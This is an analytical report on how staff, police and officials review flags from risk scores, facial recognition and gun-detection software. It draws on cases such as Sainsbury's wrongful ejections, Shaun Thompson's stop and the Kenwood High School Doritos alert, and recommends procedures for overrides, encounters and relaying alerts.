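Staff also need the freedom to act when a score is low. Biber, citing the research group AlgorithmWatch, notes that 15 women who had reported their attacker were killed in 2014, and that a Spanish system for assessing domestic violence had rated 14 of them as being at low or non-specific risk. This doesn't prove that the system was worse than police officers' own judgement, especially if most reported cases got a low rating. But letting staff dismiss flags would do nothing for women like these, so a protocol should also let staff raise the alarm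 themselves.

### Who gains and who loses

Discretion can also change which groups are harmed by mistakes. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues studied this in Allegheny County in 2022. They repeated the work in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) after the county sent them corrected data. The table shows the share of reported children whose cases the county investigated. The last row estimates that share if the county had investigated every child with a high score and no others.

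| Who decided | Black children | White children | Gap in percentage points | Black rate ÷ white rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers, before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 | 1.18 |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 | 1.16 |
| The tool alone | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 | 1.36 |

Stapleton and colleagues correctly conclude that workers reduced the racial disparity in the tool's recommendations. But this compares workers' decisions with a policy of automatically following the tool, which the county never adopted. Introducing the tool made almost no difference to the disparity in workers' decisions.

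A smaller gap is also not necessarily fairer. If the tool gave Black children high scores because their families had had more contact with public agencies, the workers spared many of them an unjustified investigation. If some of those children were in more danger, the workers may have left them unprotected. The accuracy figures don't settle this. In the original data, the tool alone was right for 51.0% of children and workers using it for 46.5%, but in the corrected data the figures were 48.4% and 50.4%. The researchers concluded that they could no longer say which was more accurate.

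Better evidence comes from a randomised trial of 4,681 cases at another US child protection agency, reported in *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025). Teams of about five people decided which reports to investigate. For randomly selected families, they could also look at a score from 1 to 20 estimating a child's risk of entering foster care. They did not have to look at the score or follow it, but they looked at it in at least 73% of the decisions where it was available.

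Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children whose cases came with a score. The teams seem to have made better choices about which families to investigate, since they did not investigate more families overall or more of the children with high scores. Their notes suggest that with the score, they did not have to search through a family's history, so they paid more attention to what had changed at home.

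Black children with low scores also benefited, because teams that could see the score investigated them less often, with no clear increase in harm. This result is less certain, since Black children made up only 4% of the sample. Gaps in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income appeared to halve, but these changes were not statistically significant.

The trial shows that a score can help people who are free to ignore it. It did not test whether discretion works better than a stricter rule, because teams in both groups were free to decide. Grimon and Mills estimated this separately and concluded that requiring teams to investigate every child above a certain score would probably have produced worse and less fair results. An agency could test this directly by randomly assigning some high-scoring cases to a default rule.

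### Judges and risk scores

Results from the courts are less encouraging. Some US courts give judges a score that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime or miss a hearing if released before trial. Supporters expected these scores to sharply reduce the number of people in jail. De-Arteaga and colleagues, reviewing the research, report that one study found no effect and another found a much smaller drop than hoped, largely because judges varied so much in how often they followed the scores.

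They also describe a study of bail decisions in Kentucky by Alex Albright, in which the racial gap in detention grew after judges began using scores. This was partly because judges in counties with more white residents followed the recommendations more often. Among defendants with similar low or moderate scores, judges were also more likely to override the score if the defendant was Black.

Judges' discretion worked in defendants' favour in a Maryland study of recommended sentences that people had miscalculated. For violent offences, judges tended to follow recommendations that were too lenient and to discount those that were too harsh.

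It isn't clear why the child protection workers did better than the Kentucky judges. It may be because the workers in the randomised trial discussed each case as a group, whereas a judge usually decides alone. Grimon and Mills found that the score improved fairness more in larger teams. Workers may find it harder to act on a hunch or a prejudice when a colleague asks "why this family?"

Kentucky's experience is a good reason to make staff explain some of their overrides. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite earlier research in which holding people accountable reduced automation bias, so requiring reasons may improve decisions as well as leaving a record. It is hard to decide which choices should need an explanation.

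The Home Office's rule requires extra work from officials who want to depart from the software's advice. It would often be better to require the extra work for whichever choice could do the most harm. A judge who wants to detain someone with a low score should have to explain why, and so should a shop manager who wants to eject a customer. If a flag suggests that someone is about to attack a named person, staff should have to give a written reason for dismissing it, because wrongly dismissing it could be fatal. When both choices could do serious harm, as in child protection, staff should give a short reason either way.

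### Whether human oversight makes bad systems acceptable

In a 2022 paper, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green argued that laws relying on human oversight have a basic flaw. According to Biber's summary, the paper shows that people are unable to do the job these policies give them. Green also argued that the policies can make matters worse by making it seem acceptable to use a faulty algorithm, because an employee will supposedly catch its mistakes, and by letting the agency and its supplier blame that employee when something goes wrong.

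Green would make agencies responsible for justifying any use of an algorithm, and for producing evidence that the planned human oversight works, before they adopt it.

The face-matching experiments and the Uber case give this argument some support. In the experiments, people often accepted the software's errors even when they knew it made mistakes. Uber pointed to its reviewers but could not show what they had contributed. The habit of blaming "human error" after a wrongful accusation in a shop also fits Green's description.

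One reply is that the claim about human ability is too broad. The hotline workers in Allegheny County noticed many of the cases where the score was too low, and the teams in the randomised trial seem to have prevented injuries while deciding for themselves when to follow the score. De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude that staff should stay free to contradict the software, because technical faults like the one they studied are always possible.

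Biber agrees that human oversight cannot by itself justify using a system, partly because a reviewer may notice only obvious failures. She still considers oversight crucial, partly because a person can forgive a trivial mistake, such as a misspelled name on a benefit application, that software might treat as grounds for refusal.

These positions can be reconciled. Staff did well where they had information that the software lacked or had got wrong, enough time to use it and real authority to decide. These conditions depend on staffing and design, so an agency can check for them before it starts using a system, much as Green proposes. A law requiring a human to approve each freeze would have done little to help Bank of America's customers if one employee had to approve thousands a day, because that employee would not have had time to watch the cash-machine footage.

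## Approaching the flagged person

Staff who believe a flag don't have to speak to the person. A guard can watch from a distance or stand near the exit, which may deter a thief without accusing anyone. Keeping back can also protect staff. Pavlyuk's *Sainsbury's ejects man misidentified as offender* cites a survey by the shop workers' union Usdaw, in which 48% of staff said a customer had threatened them and 9% said one had assaulted them. Facewatch argued in TechRadar's *Sainsbury's 'dangerous' facial recognition is back, months after ejecting an innocent shopper* that a warning about a violent person gives a worker time to plan a safe response, calm things down or get help. The worker can do all of that without telling anyone to leave.

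If staff approach the person, how they do it affects how much harm a mistake causes. One employee should speak, preferably whoever compared the faces, while a colleague stays back, because three employees standing around a customer look as if they are making an arrest. Talking in a quiet aisle is less humiliating than in a checkout queue, but taking the person to a back room could feel like detention.

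Staff can start with a question such as "Can I help you find anything?", which is harmless if the flag is wrong, whereas "you're banned" is hard to take back. If they need to go further, they can explain that the system suggested a possible match, that it may be mistaken, and when and where the alleged incident happened. Without the time and place, an innocent person has nothing specific to answer. Staff should be more careful about showing the watchlist photograph, because if the match is wrong, they would reveal somebody else's alleged offence.

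The person should then be able to reply with identification, a receipt or an account of where they were. Staff should stop if the reply contradicts the match, if they disagree among themselves, or if nobody is sure that this customer is the person the camera recorded. They also need permission to apologise and walk away, because a worker who expects to get in trouble for backing down has a reason to press on.

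### Warren Rajah at Elephant and Castle

Sainsbury's staff ejected Warren Rajah from their Elephant and Castle store on 27 January 2026. According to Pavlyuk, Rajah said that three employees, including a security guard, approached him and asked whether he shopped there regularly. One of them looked from him to her phone, then nodded to the others, and they told him to leave. LBC's *Sainsbury's suspends facial recognition technology at south London branch* quotes him as saying that he had the guard on his left and two managers on his right. When he asked for a reason, staff pointed him to a poster about facial recognition and told him to contact Facewatch.

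The listed person who triggered the alert was in the store at the same time, according to Newswav's *Sainsbury's shopper felt like a criminal after facial recognition error*, so staff seem to have picked out the wrong customer. Both companies gave this explanation, and Sainsbury's promised the store's managers more training.

Facewatch also told Rajah that it "did not play any part" in the approach. That is hard to accept, since staff were acting on a Facewatch alert. Rajah thought staff lacked training and complained that they gave him no proper way to challenge the decision.

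Sainsbury's promises on its website that trained colleagues review every alert before anyone acts. Rajah says somebody looked at a phone and at him, so the check seems to have happened and failed. The companies did not say in their statements whether the two men looked alike, which picture was on the phone, or whether the other two employees saw it. If those employees relied on their colleague's nod, only one person had checked.

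It is also unclear what happened to the listed person. If staff stopped looking after they ejected Rajah, an innocent customer, they left the person they were worried about in the shop.

### Matt Arnold at East Dulwich

Managers approached Matt Arnold while he was paying for his shopping on 6 August 2026. He had scanned his Nectar loyalty card and a trolley of drinks and snacks for a comedy night, and was waiting for someone to approve the alcohol. Asian Trader reports that two managers told him they could not serve him because of an incident "earlier in the week". Arnold said a member of staff told him the AI had identified him.

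The managers tried to escort him out, but he insisted on walking out by himself. He asked them to keep the trolley for a colleague, who came in about five minutes later and paid for everything, according to Slashdot's *Sainsbury's Store Pauses Facial Recognition After False Shoplifting Claim*, which quotes The Guardian.

The step that failed is harder to identify here than in Rajah's case. Facewatch called the alert correct, and both companies blamed human error. IBTimes UK took this to mean that the software had correctly identified someone else, but neither company said in its press statements whose face triggered the alert.

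There are at least three possibilities:

- Another customer triggered the alert and the managers confused Arnold with them. An alert can stay on staff devices for up to an hour, which is long enough for a listed person to leave and for Arnold to fill a trolley. But this doesn't explain the red circle he saw around his own face.
- The software wrongly matched Arnold to someone on the watchlist. This would explain the red circle, but it contradicts Facewatch's statement that the alert was correct.
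- The software recognised Arnold, but the store had put the wrong person on the watchlist after the earlier incident, as B&M did with Byron Long. This fits both the red circle and a narrow sense of "correct alert", but neither company has suggested it.

The first seems most likely, because Sainsbury's staff had already made that mistake with Rajah. The companies could settle this by disclosing whose face triggered the alert and when.

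The managers also missed a good opportunity to stop. Arnold pointed out that shoplifters don't scan a full trolley and a loyalty card. That doesn't prove innocence, since someone who stole on Monday might pay on Thursday. But Arnold was at a till and about to pay, so there was no urgency. The managers could have let him finish while they checked the footage of the earlier incident.

Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch (2026), called serious mistakes "inevitable" when a national retailer runs hundreds of thousands of these checks. She is right that some mistakes will happen at that scale, but their number and severity still depend on what staff do with each alert.

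Sainsbury's asked Facewatch to suspend alerts at the store while it investigated. The company does this whenever a customer complains, to allow time for retraining or a review of the process. A suspension also deprives staff of warnings about people who really are violent. TechRadar found in October that the alerts had resumed.

### A third ejection

On 7 November 2026, a manager at the Sainsbury's in Bromley told Monia Indge to leave. Indge, a 58-year-old former teacher with terminal lung cancer, had come with her husband to buy an induction hob. Security staff surrounded her, according to HeadTopics' *Sainsbury's Facial Recognition Error Bans Terminal Cancer Patient for Life*.

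Sainsbury's again blamed human error, and Facewatch again said that its system had correctly flagged a known shoplifter. HeadTopics reports that the shoplifter had entered the store at the same time as Indge, but also that the technology matched Indge to the shoplifter. The second claim contradicts Facewatch's account. If Facewatch is right, the staff made the same mistake as in Rajah's case.

Three such incidents in ten months, each in a different store, suggest that retraining one store at a time isn't enough. They don't show that staff are getting worse, because the system was also spreading to more stores. Sainsbury's was using it in only seven stores when staff ejected Rajah. By the summer it was in 55, with up to 150 more planned before Christmas, according to Retail Gazette's *Sainsbury's pauses AI facial recognition cameras after shopper wrongly ejected*. Mistakes could therefore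 increase even if each alert is less likely to cause one.

A change to the procedure might help more than another training course. Staff must first judge whether the person on camera is the person on the watchlist, then find the person on camera among the customers in the shop. Clothing is weak evidence for the first comparison but strong evidence for the second, because people rarely change clothes while shopping.

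An alert that shows the new full-length camera image and the time of entry would let staff look for, for example, a man in a green coat who came in ten minutes ago. A store could then require staff not to approach a customer whose clothes don't match. This would probably have protected Rajah if he and the listed man were dressed differently. It would not protect a customer whom the software had wrongly matched, because the image would show that customer's own clothes.

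### How London police treat people they wrongly flag

Police officers usually have less trouble finding the person, because they stand near the cameras and can act within seconds. POST counted 10 false alerts among the Metropolitan Police's 2,077 between September 2024 and September 2025. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports that officers did not stop four of those ten people. They spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each, and arrested none of them.

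Being stopped by the police is unpleasant, but a conversation of a few minutes does much less harm than being marched out of a local shop. Few people were wrongly stopped, but this doesn't show that officers are good at rejecting false alerts. Officers stopped six of the ten people wrongly flagged (60%), while operators in the early London trials that Fussey and colleagues observed accepted about 53% of wrong matches. The difference could easily be due to chance, and some of the other four may have escaped a stop because officers lost sight of them. Still, more accurate software seems a likelier reason for the small number of wrong stops than more sceptical officers.

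The five-minute figure also covers only false alerts. Police made 962 arrests from these deployments, which leaves roughly 1,100 correct alerts that did not end in an arrest. Some of the people correctly flagged but not arrested were on the watchlist because of court-imposed conditions. For example, officers use the system to check whether registered sex offenders are obeying court orders. A correct alert can justify talking to such a person, but it does not show that they have broken the order. Judging how well officers handle these encounters would require knowing how long they last and what officers demand.

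Eight of the ten people wrongly flagged were Black, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. Big Brother Watch called this disturbing. The police replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance was not statistically significant.

Luck could explain why so many of the false alerts fell on Black people, depending on who walked past the cameras. If the software makes mistakes equally often for everyone, the chance that at least eight of ten false alerts would fall on Black people is about 5% if half of the people scanned were Black, and about 0.2% if 30% were. The small sample alone therefore doesn't settle whether the disparity was luck.

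Where police use the cameras also affects who gets stopped. Garbett (2026) argues in *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London* that police use them disproportionately in areas where a larger share of people are Black, Asian or of Mixed ethnicity than the London average. This would expose Black Londoners to more wrong stops even if the software worked equally well on every face. The watchlist could have a similar effect, because people who resemble someone on it are the most likely to trigger a false alert.

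### Shaun Thompson's stop

Police stopped Shaun Thompson near London Bridge on 23 February 2024. *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026), a High Court judgment, records that a facial recognition system had matched him to a photograph of his brother, who was on the watchlist. When he declined to give his fingerprints, officers threatened to arrest him.

Thompson's brother was on bail at the time on suspicion of inflicting grievous bodily harm on Thompson, according to the law blog Inforrm, so the officers were treating the alleged victim as the suspect.

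Brothers can be hard to tell apart, both for any face-matching system and for the officer who has to check the match. A passport with the same surname might even make the officer more suspicious. But the officer could compare the first name and date of birth with the watchlist entry, which would normally show which brother had been stopped. Thompson said in Computer Weekly's *UK High Court dismisses facial-recognition judicial review case* that his passport and bank cards weren't enough to convince the police.

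Fingerprints could also have shown that Thompson was not his brother. But refusing to give them is weak evidence of guilt, because many innocent people would not want the police to have them. Once Thompson had shown a passport, the officers should have let him go unless they had a specific reason to doubt it.

The six people stopped by mistake in 2024–25 had much shorter encounters than Thompson, whom officers held for almost 30 minutes. Practice may have improved, and Carlo says the legal challenge led the force to change its policy, but seven stops are too few to show whether it did improve.

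### What the High Court decided

Thompson and Carlo challenged the Metropolitan Police's September 2024 policy on live facial recognition. They argued that it gave officers too much freedom to decide where, why and against whom to use the technology. Under human rights law, an interference with privacy must be based on rules clear enough to prevent arbitrary decisions.

On 21 April 2026, the court rejected the claim. The policy allows deployments in only three situations: at hotspots for crime or missing persons, to protect events and important sites, and where intelligence suggests that a particular person will be present. It also sets criteria for the watchlist and requires senior officers to authorise each deployment. The judges concluded that these limits were clear enough.

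The ruling did not decide whether officers had treated Thompson lawfully, because the policy dates from almost seven months after his stop. The claimants did not argue that the policy was disproportionate, and the judges stressed that they were not assessing the merits of the technology. Computer Weekly reports that the claimants' lawyers had only "faintly asserted" the discrimination point, and that the court left open whether a challenge with proper evidence could succeed. According to Inforrm, the judges also declined to consider permanent cameras, such as those in Croydon. Thompson plans to appeal.

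In the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*, the commissioner, Sir Mark Rowley, said that the courts had "confirmed our approach is lawful". This is accurate for the deployment policy, but Rowley also said that officers on the ground decide what to do about each alert, and the case did not address how they should decide. It did not settle how long officers may keep someone after a false alert or what they may demand once the person has shown identification.

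### Training for the encounter

Courses on comparing faces have small and inconsistent benefits. The evidence is better for de-escalation training, which teaches people to calm a tense encounter and use as little force as possible.

Engel, Corsaro and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing the impact of de-escalation training on police behavior*, tested one such course with the police in Louisville, Kentucky. The course, called ICAT, teaches officers to recognise a person in crisis, listen actively, keep a safe distance and work as a team. It also teaches them to pause before acting if it is safe to wait.

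CrimeSolutions' *Integrating Communications, Assessment, and Tactics (ICAT) De-escalation Training* describes a stepped-wedge trial in Louisville. The researchers sorted the city's nine patrol divisions into three groups and randomly chose the order in which the groups took the course, between February and November 2019. They could then compare officers who had taken the course with those still waiting for it. This design is useful when a police force wants to train everybody eventually, because every division gets the course.

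*Evaluation of Integrating Communications, Assessment, and Tactics (ICAT) Training* (2025) repeated the experiment in Indianapolis with a course half as long. The table shows how outcomes changed after the training.

| | Louisville | Indianapolis |
|---|---|---|
| Officers trained | 1,049 | 1,563 |
| Length of course | 16 hours | 8 hours |
| People against whom police used force | 28.1% fewer | 19.6% fewer |
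| Injuries to members of the public | 26.3% fewer | 25.2% fewer people injured |
| Injuries to officers | 36.0% fewer | No significant increase |

These are large effects for a one- or two-day course. In 2018, Louisville police used force against 458 people, and recorded 124 injuries to the public and 80 to officers. At those rates, the reductions would mean about 130 fewer people subjected to force each year, 33 fewer injuries to the public and 29 fewer to officers.

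The Louisville trial has some weaknesses. It randomised only three groups, and no untrained patrol division remained for comparison after November 2019. The data also run until April 2020, when the pandemic had begun to change police work. Engel and colleagues considered other explanations and found that force fell by more than arrests did. The similar result in Indianapolis makes chance a less likely explanation.

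In Indianapolis, the training improved officers' attitudes immediately, but much of the improvement faded. Officers were more likely to keep using the skills if their supervisors and colleagues supported them, but the department did little to reinforce the training. Much of the benefit would probably also fade in a shop that trains its managers once and never follows up.

### How far the police results apply to shops

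ICAT is meant for encounters with people who are behaving erratically and do not have a gun. Some shoplifters fit that description, but Rajah and Arnold did not. Neither man accused staff of hitting or restraining him. The harm came from ejecting the wrong person in public, and neither police trial measured that kind of harm. A calmer manager might have frightened Rajah less, but would still have thrown him out.

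There is some evidence that de-escalation training also helps outside policing. *Effectiveness of CRSCE-Based De-escalation Training on Reducing Physical Restraint in Psychiatric Hospitals* found that after the training, nurses physically restrained patients less often and for less time, and fewer nurses were hurt while doing so. But restraint is a regular part of work on some psychiatric wards, while many shop workers may never need to touch a customer.

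De-escalation training is most likely to help shops when a correctly flagged person becomes aggressive or a wrongly flagged person is understandably angry. Keeping a distance, listening and pausing are useful in both cases. When the flag is wrong, pausing may be the most valuable of the three because it gives staff time to look at the picture again.

A course for shop staff could build on this by having trainees practise the tasks that went wrong at Sainsbury's. They could search a busy shop for the person in an alert, start a conversation without making an accusation, and respond when the customer produces identification. In some exercises, the right response should be to apologise and leave.

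Supermarkets employ many part-time workers, so training everyone for 8 or 16 hours would be expensive. A cheaper rule would let any worker watch a flagged customer but allow only trained staff to approach. When no trained worker is on shift, the others can keep their distance and call for help if the person becomes violent.

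## Passing a flag to the police

Police who use live facial recognition see the alert themselves, but when a shop or school calls them about a flag, the responding officers usually know only what a dispatcher has told them. The caller may have seen a blurry picture marked as a possible match, but the officers may hear that a man has a gun.

A warning can come to sound more certain as people pass it on, even if nobody lies, because people shorten messages and words such as "possibly" are easy to drop. Suppose each person who relays a warning has an 80% chance of mentioning that it is uncertain. After four people have relayed it, there is a 41% chance that the officers hear about the uncertainty (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

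### How one search became two pieces of evidence

A flag can be passed on in writing, as happened with Kimberlee Williams, an Oklahoma grandmother. Yu and Wessler, lawyers at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), tell her side of the case. In 2019 and 2020, someone impersonated customers at bank branches in three Maryland counties and withdrew thousands of dollars. A bank investigator emailed a picture of the suspect to Crimedex, a national mailing list for police and private investigators. Someone on the list ran the picture through facial recognition software and sent back Williams's name and photograph.

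The bank investigator told police in Montgomery County that facial recognition software had identified Williams, but not who had run the search or how. The investigator gave police in the other two counties even less information, writing that the suspect had been "recognized" as Williams, "a suspect in" the Montgomery County case.

The claim that somebody had recognised Williams and the claim that another force suspected her both came from one search by an unnamed person, but to those two police forces they would have looked independent. The detectives compared the photographs and thought the two women looked similar, but did not check whether Williams had been in Maryland. She had never been there, and she spent six months in jail before prosecutors dropped the last charges.

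### What a message should include

Anyone who passes a flag to the police should tell them:

- where the information came from, and whether it repeats an earlier report
- who has checked it, and what they concluded
- what is still uncertain, with the original picture attached
- whether anyone has cancelled the flag, or when to expect a decision

A school could send the police this message: "Camera software flagged a possible gun outside the gym at 7:04. No witness has reported one. Safety staff are checking the picture and will confirm or cancel by 7:06." This takes a few seconds longer to read than "suspicious person with a weapon", but it lets officers know that there may be no weapon.

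### The alert at Kenwood High School

On 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was waiting with friends outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after football practice. He had a packet of Doritos. Omnilert, the software the school system uses to search camera images for guns, flagged him as possibly holding one. Omnilert's monitoring team looked at the image and forwarded it. According to a later lawsuit, described in IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*, the alert showed a confidence rating of 90%.

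The alert went out at 7:04 p.m. The Baltimore Banner reports that 15 people received it, five from the school system and ten from the county police. Only the school system's safety department was supposed to decide what to do. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) says other staff receive alerts "for awareness purposes". By 7:06, two school safety officials and a police sergeant had reviewed the alert and cancelled it.

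The school's principal, Kate Smith, contacted the police officer assigned to the school at 7:17. Because it was after school hours, the officer called the local precinct. Police arrived at 7:23 in response to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon". They pointed guns at Allen, handcuffed him and searched him. The lawsuit alleges that they also handcuffed and searched three of his friends.

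Several simple rules could have stopped this. The 7:21 dispatch time in the table comes from the lawsuit.

| Time | What happened | Rule that could have stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| 7:04 | The alert went to 15 people before the safety department had checked it | Send alerts only to reviewers until they have made a decision |
| 7:06 | The cancellation arrived as a separate text message | Mark the original alert as cancelled, and make every recipient confirm that they have seen this |
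| 7:17 | The principal contacted the school's police officer | Call the safety department first, unless you have seen a weapon yourself |
| 7:17–7:21 | The school's police officer passed the report to the precinct | Ask the safety department whether the alert is still active |
| 7:21 | A dispatcher sent officers to the school | Ask where the report came from and who has checked it |
| 7:23 | Officers approached with guns drawn | Look at the picture first if nobody is in immediate danger |

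The first rule is the most reliable because nobody has to remember it in a crisis. Charles County, another Maryland district that uses Omnilert, sends alerts only to its security team. Its safety director, Jason Stoddard, told The Baltimore Banner that "principals are not security experts". Stoddard can usually send a principal the picture, ask who the student is, and then call the parents if the gun was a toy. Baltimore County is much larger, so its safety department may need more staff to do the same.

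The last rule is the weakest. WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police* reports an allegation that the officers had the picture but didn't review it before drawing their guns. Looking at it might not have helped. According to the lawsuit, the officials who cancelled the alert recognised a packet of crisps. Allen, who saw the picture, also said it looked like one, but an Omnilert spokesperson said the object still looked like a gun to most people.

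The delay should also have prompted someone to ask what the safety department had decided, since the alert was already 13 minutes old when the principal made the report.

### What the principal knew

The school system's account changed within days. A spokesperson first said that Smith did not know about the cancellation and had followed protocol by alerting the school's police officer. She later said that administrators are expected to work directly with the central safety staff. According to the legal group Public Justice (2025), the safety department had ruled out a threat and so had not called the police, but Smith then contacted the officer "independently".

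Maryland's Inspector General for Education reported on the incident in November 2025. Smith told investigators that she had opened the alert from a text message, paused the video and enlarged the image. She noticed the cancellation only after police told her they had cleared the school grounds. The investigators found that zooming in on a phone could make someone miss the cancellation text.

The students' lawsuit, filed on 17 November 2026, puts more blame on Smith. WMAR-2 News reports that it accuses her of overriding the cancellation, which suggests that she knew about it. But IBTimes UK's summary of the complaint says only that she did not acknowledge the notice, which is consistent with her having missed it. No court has ruled on the allegations.

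CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system* says the safety department cancelled the alert after police had found no weapon. This order of events is probably wrong, because it contradicts both the official timeline and the lawsuit.

If Smith missed the notice, a better display might have prevented the incident. If she saw it and still believed there was a gun, she needed a quick way to ask for a second review.

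### Making a cancellation work

The cancellation at Kenwood went to everyone who had received the original alert, but that wasn't enough. A school should also check that people have read the cancellation. The system could ask each recipient to confirm, and a member of the safety team could phone anyone who hasn't done so within a minute. Anyone who forwarded the alert should have to forward the cancellation too.

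Police dispatchers also need to receive the cancellation. The Inspector General found that the school system loses control of alerts once the police are involved, according to WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*. If dispatchers can see that reviewers have cancelled an alert, they need not send armed officers to the school in response to a later call about the same picture.

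Staff should be able to reopen a canceled alert, because reviewers can overlook a real gun, but only through the people who canceled it, who can explain what they saw. Omnilert said after the lawsuit that "a canceled alert must stay canceled", which is too strict. Someone who sees a gun in person should call the police immediately.

The school system responded mainly with training. The superintendent at first rejected a comprehensive evaluation and said the program "did what it was supposed to do", according to Government Technology's *AI Monitoring Mistake at Baltimore Schools Sparks Controversy*. A week after the incident, officials promised to remind staff each year how to handle alerts and told administrators to take concerns to a senior safety or schools official. They also said the police would remind school officers of the after-hours procedure.

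The Inspector General recommended training executive staff and police twice a year and reviewing how many people receive alerts. The office also wanted staff to use the Omnilert app instead of text messages so that everyone sees alerts in the same format. The school system said it would adopt the recommendations and had retrained all administrators and its police partners in November.

Training may help, but the investigators received no attendance records, so they could not confirm that principals had attended the original sessions. Sending unconfirmed alerts to fewer people would probably help more, because a principal who never receives one can't pass it on by mistake.

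The Inspector General found no evidence that Omnilert's software was racially biased. Allen is Black, and his grandfather questioned whether the principal would have contacted the police about white students. A finding about the software doesn't show whether race affected the principal's decision.

### How a dispatcher's words affect officers

The words "with a weapon" can change what officers perceive when they arrive. Paul Taylor, a criminologist at the University of Colorado Denver, tested this in an experiment described in the university's *Police shootings linked to inaccurate dispatch information* (2020).

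In Taylor's experiment, more than 300 serving officers, each carrying a laser gun, listened to a recorded dispatch call about a possible trespasser. Taylor randomly varied what they heard. The officers then faced a video of a man who matched the description and quickly pulled a mobile phone from his pocket.

| Update after the first call | Officers who shot the man |
|---|---|
| None | 28% |
| He "appeared to be holding a gun" | 62% |
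| He "appeared to be talking on a cellphone" | 6% |

A false report of a gun more than doubled the share of officers who shot an unarmed man, while an accurate update cut that share by more than three-quarters. Taylor concluded that officers interpreted the man's movements in light of what they had heard, rather than simply putting their own safety first.

The officers knew that nobody could be hurt, so these percentages don't predict how often police would shoot in real encounters. But the random assignment is good evidence that the message caused the difference. Telling an officer that someone has a phone may protect an unarmed person, but it could slow the officer's response if the person actually has a gun. A dispatcher who isn't sure what the person is holding should say so instead of choosing the more reassuring description.

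Evidence from real calls supports this. The Council on Criminal Justice (2024), summarising research by Gillooly, reports that officers were about 42 percentage points more likely to treat a call about mental health or a public assault as high priority at the scene if dispatch had done so. Gillooly (2019) used the arrest of Harvard professor Henry Louis Gates Jr. as an example. Gates had been trying to unjam his own front door, and a dispatcher sent an officer to investigate a possible break-in.

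Taylor recommends tactics that give officers more time where possible. At Kenwood, for example, officers could have watched the group from a safe distance while someone called the school system's safety department.

### When speed matters

Delays can also be deadly. In May 2022, a gunman killed 21 people at a school in Uvalde, Texas. A state legislative committee found that the school's alert system had not warned staff properly, even though the principal had triggered it. According to Good Morning America, the committee concluded that more could probably have been done to protect teachers and students if the alert had reached more teachers sooner.

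That warning came from a principal responding to an actual attacker. The case for sending police immediately is weaker when the only evidence is a camera alert. Baltimore County's staff have received thousands of Omnilert alerts since 2023, and the Inspector General found that fewer than 1% required contacting the police.

Checking can also be fast. Reviewers at Kenwood took about two minutes, and police arrived six minutes after the principal's report. If the gun had been real and reviewers had called the police after confirming it, officers might have arrived eight minutes after the alert instead of six.

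A district could save those two minutes by notifying police while the check continues. The dispatcher would send a car, and officers would wait near the school until reviewers confirmed or cancelled the alert. If reviewers had not answered within two minutes, officers would go in, knowing that nobody had confirmed the gun. Meanwhile, the school could keep students indoors, which does little harm if the alert is false.

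The students' lawyer says the county gets 12 false alerts a day. Sending a car each time would take police away from other calls, and officers might stop taking the alerts seriously. It makes more sense to save this response for alerts backed by other evidence, such as an emergency call or the sound of gunfire. For other alerts, a police officer can take part in the review, as in Baltimore County, so that police can start responding as soon as the reviewers confirm a threat.

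Schools also can't assume there is no gun just because the software hasn't flagged one. In January 2025, a student shot and killed a classmate at Antioch High School in Nashville. NewsChannel 5's *Tennessee student injured in Antioch High School shooting sues gun detection company* reports a lawsuit's claim that Omnilert was running there and failed to detect the gun. The complaint quotes a school district spokesperson as saying the shooter wasn't close enough to the camera.

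### Matches on number plates

Even when the police run the software themselves, they sometimes lose track of what anyone has checked. In 2009, a camera on a San Francisco police car misread one digit of Denise Green's number plate. The officers in the car could not read the plate in the dark, so they radioed the misread number to a dispatcher, who confirmed that it belonged to a stolen vehicle. A sergeant who heard this stopped Green without checking her full plate. Officers pointed guns at her and handcuffed her.

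The dispatcher had confirmed that the number was on the stolen list, but nobody had confirmed that it was Green's. The stolen vehicle was a truck, and Green was driving a Lexus.

In *Green v. City and County of San Francisco* (2014), a federal appeals court ruled that an unconfirmed match from a license plate camera was not enough by itself to justify a stop. The court allowed Green's lawsuit to go to a jury, which would have to decide whether the sergeant who stopped her could reasonably have assumed that his colleagues had checked the plate.

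Even a correctly read plate may lead police to the wrong vehicle. In August 2020, police in Aurora, Colorado, drew their guns on Brittney Gilliam and four girls in her car. Her plate had the same number as a stolen motorcycle from Montana. Before stopping anyone, officers should compare the number, the state and the type of vehicle, and tell colleagues which of these they have checked. Even a confirmed match to a stolen vehicle doesn't show that the driver is armed.

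### Wrongful arrests after face matches

Officers can check a number plate match by reading the plate, but a wrong face match can still look convincing. By June 2026, US police were known to have wrongly arrested at least 15 people after false face matches, according to the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026). The Federation of American Scientists had counted at least nine in March, though the two organisations may have used different criteria.

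The true number is probably higher, because police don't always disclose that they used facial recognition and a case can take years to come to light. The ACLU accuses Maryland police of concealing its use from the court when they applied for a warrant against Kimberlee Williams. The Federation of American Scientists reports that facial recognition led to 2,878 arrests by New York police in the first five years they used it. Nobody can calculate a national error rate without knowing how many such arrests police have made and how many were wrong.

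The case of Angela Lipps suggests that a police department's rules can matter more than a facial recognition match. In 2025, a woman used false identification to commit bank fraud in Fargo and West Fargo, two neighbouring cities in North Dakota. Facial recognition software wrongly matched her to Lipps, who lived in Tennessee. According to Lipps's lawsuit, as reported by the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, West Fargo police declined to bring charges because nobody had confirmed the match, while Fargo police treated it as a positive identification.

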